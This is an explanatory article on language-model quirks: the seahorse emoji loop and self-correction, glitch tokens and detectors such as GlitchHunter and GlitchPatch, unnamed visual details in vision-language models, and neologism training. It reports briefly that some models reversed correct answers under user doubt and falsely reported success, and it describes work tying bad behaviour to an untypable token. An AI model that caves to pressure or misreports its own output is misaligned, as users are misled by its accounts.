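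The failed attempts give the model some evidence that the emoji doesn't exist, and models differ in how they respond to it. In Vogel's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried several emoji and then concluded that there was no seahorse, while GPT-5's chat version continued for longer and sometimes never recovered. Other models don't detect the error. In a sample answer on SeahorseBench, Qwen2.5 7B printed a dinosaur emoji, described it as part of the fish family and stopped.

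A model may also reach a correct conclusion and then reverse it. In one posted conversation, Claude 4 printed a unicorn and an octopus, then said there was probably no seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it said there was one and printed a wave. A model can also be wrong about what it has just written. When Opper asked GPT-5 to type the emoji and confirm that it had done so, the model printed a unicorn and reported success in one run, but in another it said it had not typed a seahorse.

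*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines self-correction as a rhetorical figure, argues that self-correction improves answers only when it rests on something concrete, such as a tool result or a retrieved fact. For the seahorse, searching the Unicode list would be enough. A model can reread its last emoji and notice the wrong animal, but it could do this hundreds of times without checking whether a seahorse emoji exists.

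Vogel speculates that reinforcement learning may help because the model is scored on answers it writes itself, whereas in pre-training it predicts existing text. It could therefore learn what happens when it tries to print something for which there is no output. Vogel did not test the idea, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both produced these loops even after reinforcement learning.

### Dating a change in the training data

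The corrections were surprising because they appeared in the visible answers of models that were not meant to reason at length. Remarks like "wait, that's wrong" are common in the long drafts that reasoning models write before they answer. In *Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data* (2025), Pratyush Maini asks why models without such a draft had also begun to "think out loud". He uses the seahorse question to estimate when such text entered OpenAI's training data. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* describes the work as a benchmark of this change in OpenAI models from June 2023 to August 2025.

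The method compares older and newer models. If older models print a wrong emoji and stop, while newer ones print it and then correct it, their training must have changed in between. A natural explanation would be that the newer models' training text included more examples of self-correction, which published writing usually lacks because writers remove their mistakes first.

Researchers have trained models on such data. Ye, Xu and colleagues added wrong solution steps, each followed by its correction, to the pre-training text of small models. On synthetic math problems, these models were more accurate than ones trained on the same amount of error-free text. In *Thinking Mid-training*, researchers at Meta had a model insert written thoughts into ordinary documents, then trained another model on those documents before the usual training for instructions and reasoning. Maini's explanation is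 therefore technically realistic, but these experiments don't show what OpenAI did.

The behavior can also arise in other ways. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found self-correction in OLMo 2 7B, an open model, after pre-training on 4 trillion tokens. The ability appeared early and improved steadily with more training, so a larger model might start to correct itself without a deliberate change in the data. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without earlier training on reasoning traces. A company could then teach its other models the same behavior by training them on such a model's answers.

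The seahorse question has a further weakness as a dating tool, because the loop depends on several abilities. A model has to say that the emoji exists, print a wrong one, identify it from its bytes and then comment on the mistake. An older model that could not tell a tropical fish from a seahorse in its own output would not notice the mistake. A better test would place obvious errors of many kinds in the answers of old and new models and measure how often each model corrects them. A sudden rise in the rate for all kinds of errors would strengthen Maini's case, though it still wouldn't show which stage of training was responsible.

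### Similar failures and later models

Some users saw the same problem with the rare word "ununderstandable". Spicker describes a Reddit thread, which he could not fully verify, in which models denied that it was a word, defined it incorrectly or used it awkwardly. In both cases the reported error is a wrong claim about whether something exists, although models deny the word and affirm the emoji. The resemblance is limited because "ununderstandable" follows the normal rules of English and a model can write it from smaller tokens, while there is no seahorse emoji to output.

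SeahorseBench was an early attempt to compare models on the seahorse question. It gives each model a "delusion score", based on questions such as whether the model tells users to find the emoji themselves. The scoring is informal and hard to interpret. The September 8, 2025 release lists three models, including Kimi K2, with an average success rate of 100% and an average delusion score of 0. A sample answer from Kimi K2 two days later began with yes, followed by a unicorn, a horse and an octopus, and ended by denying that a standalone seahorse emoji exists while inventing a combined one. The releases from that month are useful as a collection of answers but not as a ranking, and they predate all 2026 models.

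More recent answers come from Opper's polls. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, all five models, including GPT-5.4, answered no. Sonar Pro cited Emojipedia, so it did not have to rely on memory. In another poll, all six models answered yes. The table lists answers from six polls.

| Model | Is there a seahorse emoji? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes |
| o3 | No |
| GPT-5 | Yes in two polls |
| GPT-5.4 | No in two polls |
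| Claude Opus 4 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, then withdrawn in the same answer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No in two polls |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No |
| Grok 4.20 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | No in one poll, yes in another |

Claude Opus 4.5 still produced a short version of the loop. It answered that the emoji exists, printed a squid, identified it as a squid and ended by expressing doubt that a seahorse emoji existed. Grok 4.20 gave a false code for the emoji and dated it to 2017. Kimi K2.5 changed its answer, which shows that a single reply proves little, and most models in the table have only one or two replies. The polls suggest that the error became less common in the newer models of early 2026, but they are too small to give a rate for any model.

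The later models may have learned only the answer to this question, as probably happened with the number of r's in "strawberry". After September 2025, many web pages stated that there is no seahorse emoji, and developers had an obvious reason to test for it. Asking about less famous missing emoji would show whether the models have become better at recognizing which emoji don't exist.

Some models correctly answer that there is no seahorse emoji. Even if they memorized that answer, their success counts against Spicker's claim that factual training can't solve the problem. These models can't print a seahorse emoji either, since Unicode doesn't have one, but when they say no at the start, they don't go on to try.

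## Glitch tokens

A model can't print a seahorse emoji because no string for it exists. With a glitch token, the string exists and has its own token, but the model has learned little or nothing about that token. When the string appears in a prompt, the model may misread it, repeat a different word or stop mid-answer.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the first well-known glitch tokens by accident, as described in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were sorting the embeddings of GPT models into clusters of similar vectors, and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's center to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings kept turning up whatever the cluster's subject, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow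 and Watkins had first suspected, wrongly, that they had the shortest vectors.

Asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". It turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and " guiActiveUn" into "reception", and with most of the other strings it stalled after the opening quotation mark. An older model, GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta, wrote that it couldn't hear the user, answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and responded to "EStreamFrame" with "SpaceEngineers", another glitch token. Some of its answers changed from run to run even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was picked.

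Rumbelow and Watkins then prompted the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It repeated all but a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat most of those when it received them in lists of 50. That left 374 tokens, which they divided into about 133 "truly weird" ones and 241 that "merely confused" the model. The confusing ones are mostly pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty", which looks more like a tendency to complete words than a failure to recognize the token.

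Many of the glitch tokens come from highly repetitive online text. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward one post at a time. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from an online shop's software, and ten of the tokens appear in files from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program. Three others are nested pieces of the Japanese for "thirty-one", probably from an ice cream chain's promotion in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. By February 14, 2023, OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT, but the older model still behaved strangely.

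### How a token can miss its training

Developers train the tokenizer before the model, often on different text. BPE creates a token for any string that is frequent enough in the tokenizer's text. If developers leave the pages that contained the string out of the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model gets little or no training on it.

BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. It had to create " TheNitrome" before it could create " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter token remains even if the text almost never contains it without "Fan". A single document can be enough to create such tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to one file, which ran together the words of a Latin placeholder text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

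The effect on the model differs between the two ends of the network. A token's input embedding changes only when the token appears in the input. If it never does, the embedding keeps its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the training uses weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly toward zero at each step. The token's row in the unembedding matrix, by contrast, takes part in every prediction. If training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each prediction changes the row by

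Δw_i = −η (p_i − y_i) h

Here h is the final vector, p_i is the probability the model gave to token i, and y_i is 1 if token i came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, y_i is always 0, so every step moves its row a little away from h. All such tokens receive similar updates, and their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table for input and output ("tied" embeddings), so these updates change the input embedding too.

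If mismatched text is the cause, a model trained on the same text as its tokenizer should have few under-trained tokens, and a model trained on different text should have more. Land and Bartolo report counts for two tokenizers that several models share. For each model, they tested the 2% of tokens that looked most likely to be under-trained and counted those that the model gave a probability below 1% even after the prompt repeated them several times.

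| Tokenizer | Model | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the same collection of text as their tokenizer, while OLMo was trained on a different one. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI made the tokenizer. But training text isn't the only factor. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed glitch tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, although they share a tokenizer.

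### Incomplete bytes

Among the 50 tokens nearest to the average embedding in GPT-J, 13 are single bytes that software displays as a replacement character. They are the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 (C0, C1 and F5 to FF). A tokenizer that includes all 256 bytes has a token for each of them, but a model can't learn anything about these tokens from correctly encoded text.

Other tokens hold only part of a character. Some of these are common, such as the one that begins most emoji. Others are left over from BPE, which may merge the bytes of a rare character in several steps and keep a token for each step. Land and Bartolo list these tokens separately because part of a character can't be put into an ordinary text prompt. Problems also arise when the vocabulary lacks a byte. StarCoder2 has no token for the byte F1, so its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker.

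Emoji can have the reverse problem, a complete token that the tokenizer never uses. Cohere manually added more than 1,400 emoji to the vocabulary of its Command R models. When Land and Bartolo turned these tokens into text and back, the tokenizer returned different tokens, and the embeddings showed that the models had never trained on the added ones.

### Can the output layer select them?

*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* proposes that models fail to repeat glitch tokens because of a problem with producing them rather than reading them. In GPT-2, a token whose embedding is near the average of all embeddings also has an output vector in the middle of the others. If that vector lies inside the convex hull of the other output vectors, greedy decoding can never pick the token.

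The evidence that models can't write glitch tokens because their embeddings lie near the average is weak. The exact test by Grivas and colleagues found no tokens that GPT-2 can't write. The argument also depends on tied embeddings, but GPT-J has separate input and output tables and adds a bias to each logit, so a token's place in the input table doesn't determine whether the model can write it. Rumbelow and Watkins, who discovered the pattern, admit that they have no good argument for why rarely trained tokens should lie near the average.

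A simpler reason why models don't write these tokens may be that training updates have moved the tokens' output rows away from the final vectors the model usually produces. Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns a shared direction that gives all these tokens very low logits. Some final vector might still select such a token, but training never pushed the earlier layers to produce that vector.

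Neither account of the output layer explains why models also misread the strings. When asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", the GPT-3 model sometimes spelled out a word beginning "L, o, r, o, w, i, n" instead. Spelling required only single-letter tokens, which the model could write, so an unselectable token can't explain the wrong letters, and the model seems not to have identified the string it received.

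### Finding under-trained tokens

Testing every token with a prompt is slow, so Land and Bartolo first look for suspicious embeddings. They set aside incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces. For models with separate input and output tables, they then rank the rest by the length of the input embedding, since weight decay should have shrunk the embeddings of unused tokens.

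For models with tied embeddings, they compare each output row w_i with the average row u of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders or impossible bytes:

distance_i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (|w_i| |u|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A distance near 0 means the token's row points in nearly the same direction as the rows of unused tokens, so the token is probably under-trained.

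The last step uses three prompts to check whether the model can repeat the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores. The first presents a device that repeats its input exactly, followed by many identical examples. The second is a question about what the string means, and the third repeats the string several times. Land and Bartolo confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

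The training text of OLMo v1.7 is public, so the embedding scores could be compared with how often each token occurred in it. The two correlated strongly over the entire range of frequencies. Of all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the repetition check, and 175 of those were among the 993 flagged by embedding score. In most of the models tested, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

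Outsiders cannot see the weights of commercial models, but they can test tokens known from open models with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo hid such strings in a list of passwords and asked the models to reformat the list without changing anything. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong, and then could not tell the originals from their own wrong versions. Unlike in the seahorse loop, where a model can recognize the fish it has printed, the model cannot read the original string however often it rereads it.

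### Later detectors and their different counts

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) widened the definition, counting a token as a glitch token if a model fails to repeat it, spell it with hyphens or state its length. Seven models had 7,895 such tokens in total. The paper's detector, GlitchHunter, relies on the fact that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. It links each token's embedding to its 50 nearest neighbors, divides the resulting network into clusters, and tests a small sample from each. It keeps the clusters in which it finds glitch tokens and repeats the process until there is nothing more to discard. On eight open models, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens. It took 41 to 124 minutes per model, whereas testing every token took 237 to 644.

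*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's internal activity to detect glitch tokens. It tests a random 10% of the vocabulary, records the attention weights and MLP activations for those tokens in selected layers, and trains a classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. The classifier then screens the rest of the vocabulary, and a repetition check verifies each token it flags. In Llama 2 7B, the two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31 of 32, which suggests that the deviations caused by a bad embedding grow as later layers process it.

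That final check discards every false alarm, so GlitchProber reached 100% precision. It found 64.47% of the glitch tokens on average, compared with 26.52% for GlitchHunter on the same five models. The paper also reports an average F1 score of 0.86, but the average could not exceed 0.78 with that precision and recall.

GlitchMiner, by contrast, searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask a model to repeat a token t, supply the beginning of the answer, and measure the entropy of the prediction at the point where the token should appear:

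H(t) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and H is high when the probability is spread over many of them. GlitchMiner starts from one token and uses the gradient of H to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbors. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in response to three differently worded prompts. In its first 1,000 tests per model, GlitchMiner found 612 glitch tokens on average, about 10% more than the better of two earlier methods. High entropy is only a hint, however, because a model that confidently answers "distribute" is wrong even though its entropy is low.

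The detectors are hard to compare because they are designed to find different things. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Land and Bartolo applied a strict check to only 639 suspicious tokens and confirmed 20 as under-trained. The GlitchHunter and GlitchProber studies tested the entire vocabulary of the chat version. GlitchHunter's published results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens, and the GlitchProber study counted 6,425.

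The broader counts must include many tokens that the models were well trained on. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the tokens in three popular training datasets, so as a group they aren't rare. Their examples include "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and the German word "wurden". When a model gets a token's length or spelling wrong, this may only reflect the general difficulty models have with letters inside tokens. Only the narrow definition, based on embeddings and failed repetition, reliably picks out tokens that hardly appeared in a model's training data.

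### Rare tokens in gpt-oss and GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models. These models share almost all of their vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-5, so their embeddings provide clues about which tokens might be glitch tokens in the closed models.

About 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very short embeddings, with lengths around 2. Almost all are reserved special tokens or bytes such as F5 to FF, which presumably never appeared in the training text. One exception is a five-byte sequence that may come from a page with mixed-up encodings. Its first two bytes form a Chinese character in the older GBK encoding, and its last three form another in UTF-8.

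The strangest tokens in the vocabulary are not in this group. They include advertising phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, and pieces of text in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Their embeddings have lengths of about 200, close to the longest embeddings of common English tokens, such as " code" at 244. If the models had never encountered these tokens, weight decay should have made their embeddings short. No one has explained why the embeddings are long, and a search for short ones would miss all of these tokens.

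GPT-5 nevertheless has trouble with many of them. When a user asked it to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a word that means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the string means without learning how to write it. In contrast, ChatGPT's 2023 answer to SolidGoldMagikarp, "distribute", has no obvious connection to that string.

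A larger test in September 2025 used 49 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. GPT-5 was asked four times to translate each token and name its language. It was right every time for 18 tokens, wrong every time for 19, and inconsistent for the other 12. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, always answered correctly. A language model can therefore learn these phrases, and GPT-5 probably struggles because it receives each one as a single rare token.

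The results also give clues about OpenAI's training data, which the company keeps secret. A model that can translate a token must have encountered it, so GPT-5 and gpt-oss probably learned from text that contained phrases from adult websites. The models were more likely to recognize tokens that appear more often on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.45. GitHub is a site for sharing code, but some spam and lists of blocked words there contain such phrases. The correlation is weak evidence that GitHub was the source, because phrases that are common there may also be common elsewhere.

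Reports of similar behavior continued in 2026. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a forum post about GPT-6 repeating a token endlessly and another about odd text from Claude Opus 5. Endless repetition can have other causes, so these reports don't show that under-trained tokens were responsible.

### Repairing a token by splitting it differently

The same string can be encoded as different token sequences, so a model may be able to read a glitch token's string when it is split into better-known tokens. GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, uses this to repair models without changing their weights. In the paper's example, a model asked about the single token "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but when asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. With GlitchPatch, the model also answered correctly when the name was written without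 the space.

Tang and colleagues first tried a simpler repair. They deleted the BPE merge that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8 27B, but broke normal tokens. For example, BPE builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the merge for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model handles badly. The total number of glitch tokens rose in both models.

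GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and prepares a table of replacements instead. For each glitch token, it lists the ways of covering the same bytes with normal tokens, adding at most eight. It ranks them by how often the model fails on the individual pieces and on neighboring pairs, and tests the eight best with prompts about repeating, spelling and length. Candidates that pass three basic checks get a score:

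U = N_fix/12 − 2 N_reg/m₊ − 0.02 Δ/8

N_fix is the number of the 12 scoring prompts that the original token failed and the replacement passes. N_reg is the number that the original passed and the replacement fails, m₊ is the total number that the original passed, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Suppose the original passed 6 prompts, and a replacement with two extra tokens passes 5 of the 6 that the original failed but fails 1 that the original passed. Its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005 = 0.079, above the required 0.05. GlitchPatch selects the candidate with the highest score and stores it if it also passes four further prompts. When the model is in use, a program finds glitch tokens in the input and substitutes the stored replacements.

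GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens across ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. It reduced the share of the vocabulary that failed at least one task from 14.9% to 2.3%. Three earlier methods, which change the model's weights or activations, repaired 70.7%, 58.4% and 24.6%. The 24.6% was for GlitchProber, whose developers had reported an average of 50.06% on five older models. No normal token got worse, because GlitchPatch is designed never to replace normal tokens.

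Splitting the string into smaller tokens changes the token sequence but not the text or the model's weights. If the model can then repeat the string, its layers could already process it, but it lacked a usable embedding for the single token. Repeating the string also shows that the model can write it using the smaller tokens. It does not show whether the output layer could ever select the original token.

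Some of the repairs have a more ordinary explanation, because Tang and colleagues use the broad definition of a glitch token, and smaller pieces can make any string easier to spell or measure. But GlitchPatch also repaired 82.2% of the tokens that the models failed to repeat, about the same share as for all glitch tokens. The pieces also have to be ones that the model handles well. Splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes repaired only 48% to 54% of them in the three models tested, even with no limit on length.

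Ordinary passages that contain a glitch token provide better evidence that the embeddings were at fault. After the repair, the models' training loss on the 32 tokens following the glitch token fell by 3.8% on average. Those 32 tokens were the same before and after, so the improvement can't come from an easier test. The original embedding had given the model less useful information about what would follow than the repaired one did.

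The gains were smaller on tasks that GlitchPatch had not used to choose the replacements. Tang and colleagues asked five models to copy whole sentences, complete code and answer questions about names that contain glitch tokens. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. In Qwen3.8 27B, 5% of the glitch tokens couldn't be repaired this way because they had no possible replacement, mostly because they were single bytes or other short units.

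Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors, depending on the model. Developers have to rebuild it whenever they change the weights or the tokenizer. The replacements slowed responses by 0.3% to 0.7% for requests that contained a repairable token, and by less than 0.1% on average when one request in ten contained one.

Most users would not notice the difference GlitchPatch makes. On four standard benchmarks, only 1.5% of the questions contained a token that it replaced, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66.1% to 66.7%. The repair matters more for product names, database fields and code identifiers, where a model has to reproduce an unusual string exactly.

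## Content that has no word

The reverse of a glitch token is something a model represents that has no ready name, such as the point where a bicycle's handlebars meet the stem. A phrase can describe that point, but it is longer than a name and easier to get wrong.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, contain a lot of content that has no word. They cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, which enters the network the way a token's embedding does but doesn't stand for any token in the vocabulary.

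### Matching things with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make worse use of visual details that have no name. Every question shows two images. A label marks one item in the first image, and the model must find its match among four items marked A to D in the second, so guessing scores 25%.

One task uses photographs of two objects of the same kind, such as two bicycles, with points marked on them. The researchers sorted the points by hand into those on a part with a well-known name, like the pedal, and those without one. Another task compares ten common shapes with "squiggles", which a program draws through random points. In the third, the model matches different pictures of the same person, who is either a celebrity it can name or someone invented. All the faces are of East Asian men, so the model can't rely on ethnicity or gender,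 and the same image generator made all the pictures.

The models answered either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The researchers also compared the models' internal vectors directly, choosing the option whose vectors were most similar to those of the marked item. This comparison involves no training, so it can't have learned the task as a linear probe might. But it has an advantage over the model because it receives the exact location of each item, and another because the study reports only the best layer. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for Qwen3-VL 8B.

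| Items | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Vector comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented people | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The model did worse on unnamed items in every task, and its answers fell further short of what its vectors contained. The contrast was greater in the smallest model, Qwen3-VL 2B. It matched 29.0% of squiggles, barely better than guessing, although its vectors contained enough information to identify the right one 74.2% of the time.

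The output layer can't be the cause, because "A", "B", "C" and "D" are ordinary tokens and one of them is always correct. A missing name could only matter earlier, while the model computes which letter to write.

The models' written reasoning suggests how having a name for a point helps. In one example, Qwen3-VL 2B placed the marked point on an aircraft's "nose cone", found that option C was also on the nose cone, and answered correctly. For an unnamed point on a car, it described both B and D as the top of the rear window and picked B, which was at the bottom. With squiggles, models described features that weren't there, and reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B by 19 points.

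Some results don't fit this pattern. Reasoning also lowered Qwen3-VL 2B's accuracy on celebrities, from 77.1% to 59.2%, although the model could name them. Gemma 3 4B scored close to chance on object parts, whether or not they had names.

### Names in the middle of the network

Shahgir and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the vectors of image patches in Gemma 3 12B. For a patch showing a star, the top tokens were unrelated to the image until about layer 30. Then "triangle" and "pointed" appeared, followed by "star" at about layer 34 and later "five", presumably for the star's five points. A patch from a picture of the singer Jungkook produced his name and then "BTS", his group, and a patch of a squiggle produced "legs".

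To measure this over many images, they collected the top tokens for all the patches of each item and calculated how little two items overlap:

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two items' sets of tokens. If a star produced "star", "five" and "shape" and a circle produced "circle", "round" and "shape", they would share one token out of five, for a distance of 0.8. In the layers where the tokens make sense, common shapes were further apart from each other than squiggles were, and celebrities were further apart than invented people.

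This shows that the models turn familiar images into something close to words. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar images, because the lens would miss a distinct representation that no token matches. The vector comparison shows that the squiggles have fairly distinct representations.

### Teaching names and teaching the task

If the lack of a name causes the errors, inventing names should help. The researchers trained two small models to name ten squiggles, using questions about single images so that the models never practiced matching shapes between images. They tried ordinary nouns such as "brick", human names such as "John", and random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The table shows the percentage of squiggles each model then matched correctly when answering immediately.

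| Names taught | Qwen3-VL 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0 | 50.5 |

All the names helped. When asked to reason in writing, the trained Qwen model matched one "stack of bricks" with another. A name can be useful even if it takes several tokens, since the random strings averaged 4.7 tokens and worked best for Gemma.

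However, besides attaching labels, the training improved the vector comparison (at every layer in Qwen), so the models had also become better at distinguishing these ten squiggles. Training another group of models on the same pictures without names would show how much of the gain comes from familiarity.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the original models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle images. Qwen3-VL 2B then matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. It also matched 99.0% of the simplest mazes and 62.8% of the most complex, although it had never trained on mazes and had no names for them. Its accuracy on invented people rose from 41.1% to 60.4%. The tokens shown by the lens were less distinct than after training with ordinary nouns, even though accuracy on squiggles was higher. The model had apparently learned to compare shapes without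 naming them.

### Missing names, weak information or too little practice

An alternative explanation is that the models have less information about unnamed items. The vector comparison partly supports this, since it was also less accurate for those items. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the gap between celebrities and invented people was 19.5 points in its best answers and 18.7 points in the vector comparison, so weaker information could account for nearly all of the difference in faces. The gaps were 17.4 and 7.0 points for object parts, and 42.8 and 13.9 points for shapes, so weaker information probably explains less than half of the difference in both tasks.

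Another possibility is that training seldom rewarded the models for comparing details they couldn't name. Training on only 1,000 pairs worked, which favors this explanation. The models had the information and the capacity to compare it, but apparently little practice. Names helped because language models already match words well.

Shahgir and colleagues reach a similar conclusion despite their title. They describe the reliance on names as a learned shortcut and say names are sufficient but not necessary. Still, practice on squiggles didn't remove the advantage of having a name. It raised Qwen3-VL 2B's accuracy by 15.7 points on named object parts but only 5.7 points on unnamed ones.

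### Adding words to a frozen model

Researchers have also tried to give language models new words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that humans and machines have different concepts and need new shared words, or neologisms, to communicate them.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B. They added a token to the vocabulary, gave it the embedding of a neutral word, and froze everything else in the model. Each training example paired a question, followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", with an answer that had some property, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the new embedding to make such answers more probable than the model's usual ones.

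They measured the result as the share of the gap that the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of this gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. Across seven properties, the average gap closed was 92%. Only the word for long answers did poorly, at 36%.

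Most of these properties are easy to describe in English. One that is harder to describe is that the answer is more probable than a reference answer according to Gemini, a stronger model. When the researchers asked for this property with a new word, 66.7% of answers had it, compared with 28.1% when they put five examples in the prompt. An embedding can therefore convey something that is hard to convey with a few examples.

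### How accurately models describe the new words

The training examples never defined the new words, but Gemma could sometimes explain them. When asked about the word for incorrect answers, it described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Hewitt and colleagues checked such descriptions with what they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the word in the prompt with the description and measured whether this changed the answers in the same way.

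The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but Gemini wrote the tested versions by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word as an instruction. Gemini could have inferred the property from the style of the answers. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", Gemma's answers were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this influenced Gemini's summary. Single synonyms, which came directly from Gemma, did much worse. The first one it gave closed 25% of the gap on average.

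A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The training examples for incorrect answers came from a model that had to get facts wrong, but the summary of Gemma's descriptions was an instruction to produce random words, truncated answers and misspellings. That instruction closed 127% of the gap, probably because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer.

Some synonyms seem to reflect the embedding's starting point rather than its training. The word for overusing "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

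Other synonyms work even though they look wrong to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word, after falsely claiming that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" partly reproduced the word's effect, reducing the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median length from 37 sentences to 4.

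### Reading a new word and writing it

In this method, people can use the new word to instruct the model, but the model can't write it. The researchers added a row to the embedding table but left the set of possible outputs unchanged, so the model never assigns the new token a probability.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B without blocking the new words from its output. They trained a word for answers suitable for children, but none of the training answers contained the word. When they asked the model to describe such answers, it sometimes made up terms such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word, but they didn't test this.

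Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also trained a row for each new word in the unembedding matrix so that models could write it. Their aim was to tie bad behavior to a token that users can't type. One of their words stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. Three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters were at least 93% accurate at detecting whether a text showed the behavior and at picking which of two texts showed more of it. Naming the behavior with the new token was harder, with accuracy of 69% to 100% for the sports, finance and coding words in Qwen and OLMo, but only 44% to 65% for the sports and finance words in Gemma.

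The models were much worse at explaining the sports word. Qwen's most common one-word answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo gave "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of "thing", the word training had started from. A model can therefore use a word correctly without being able to define it.

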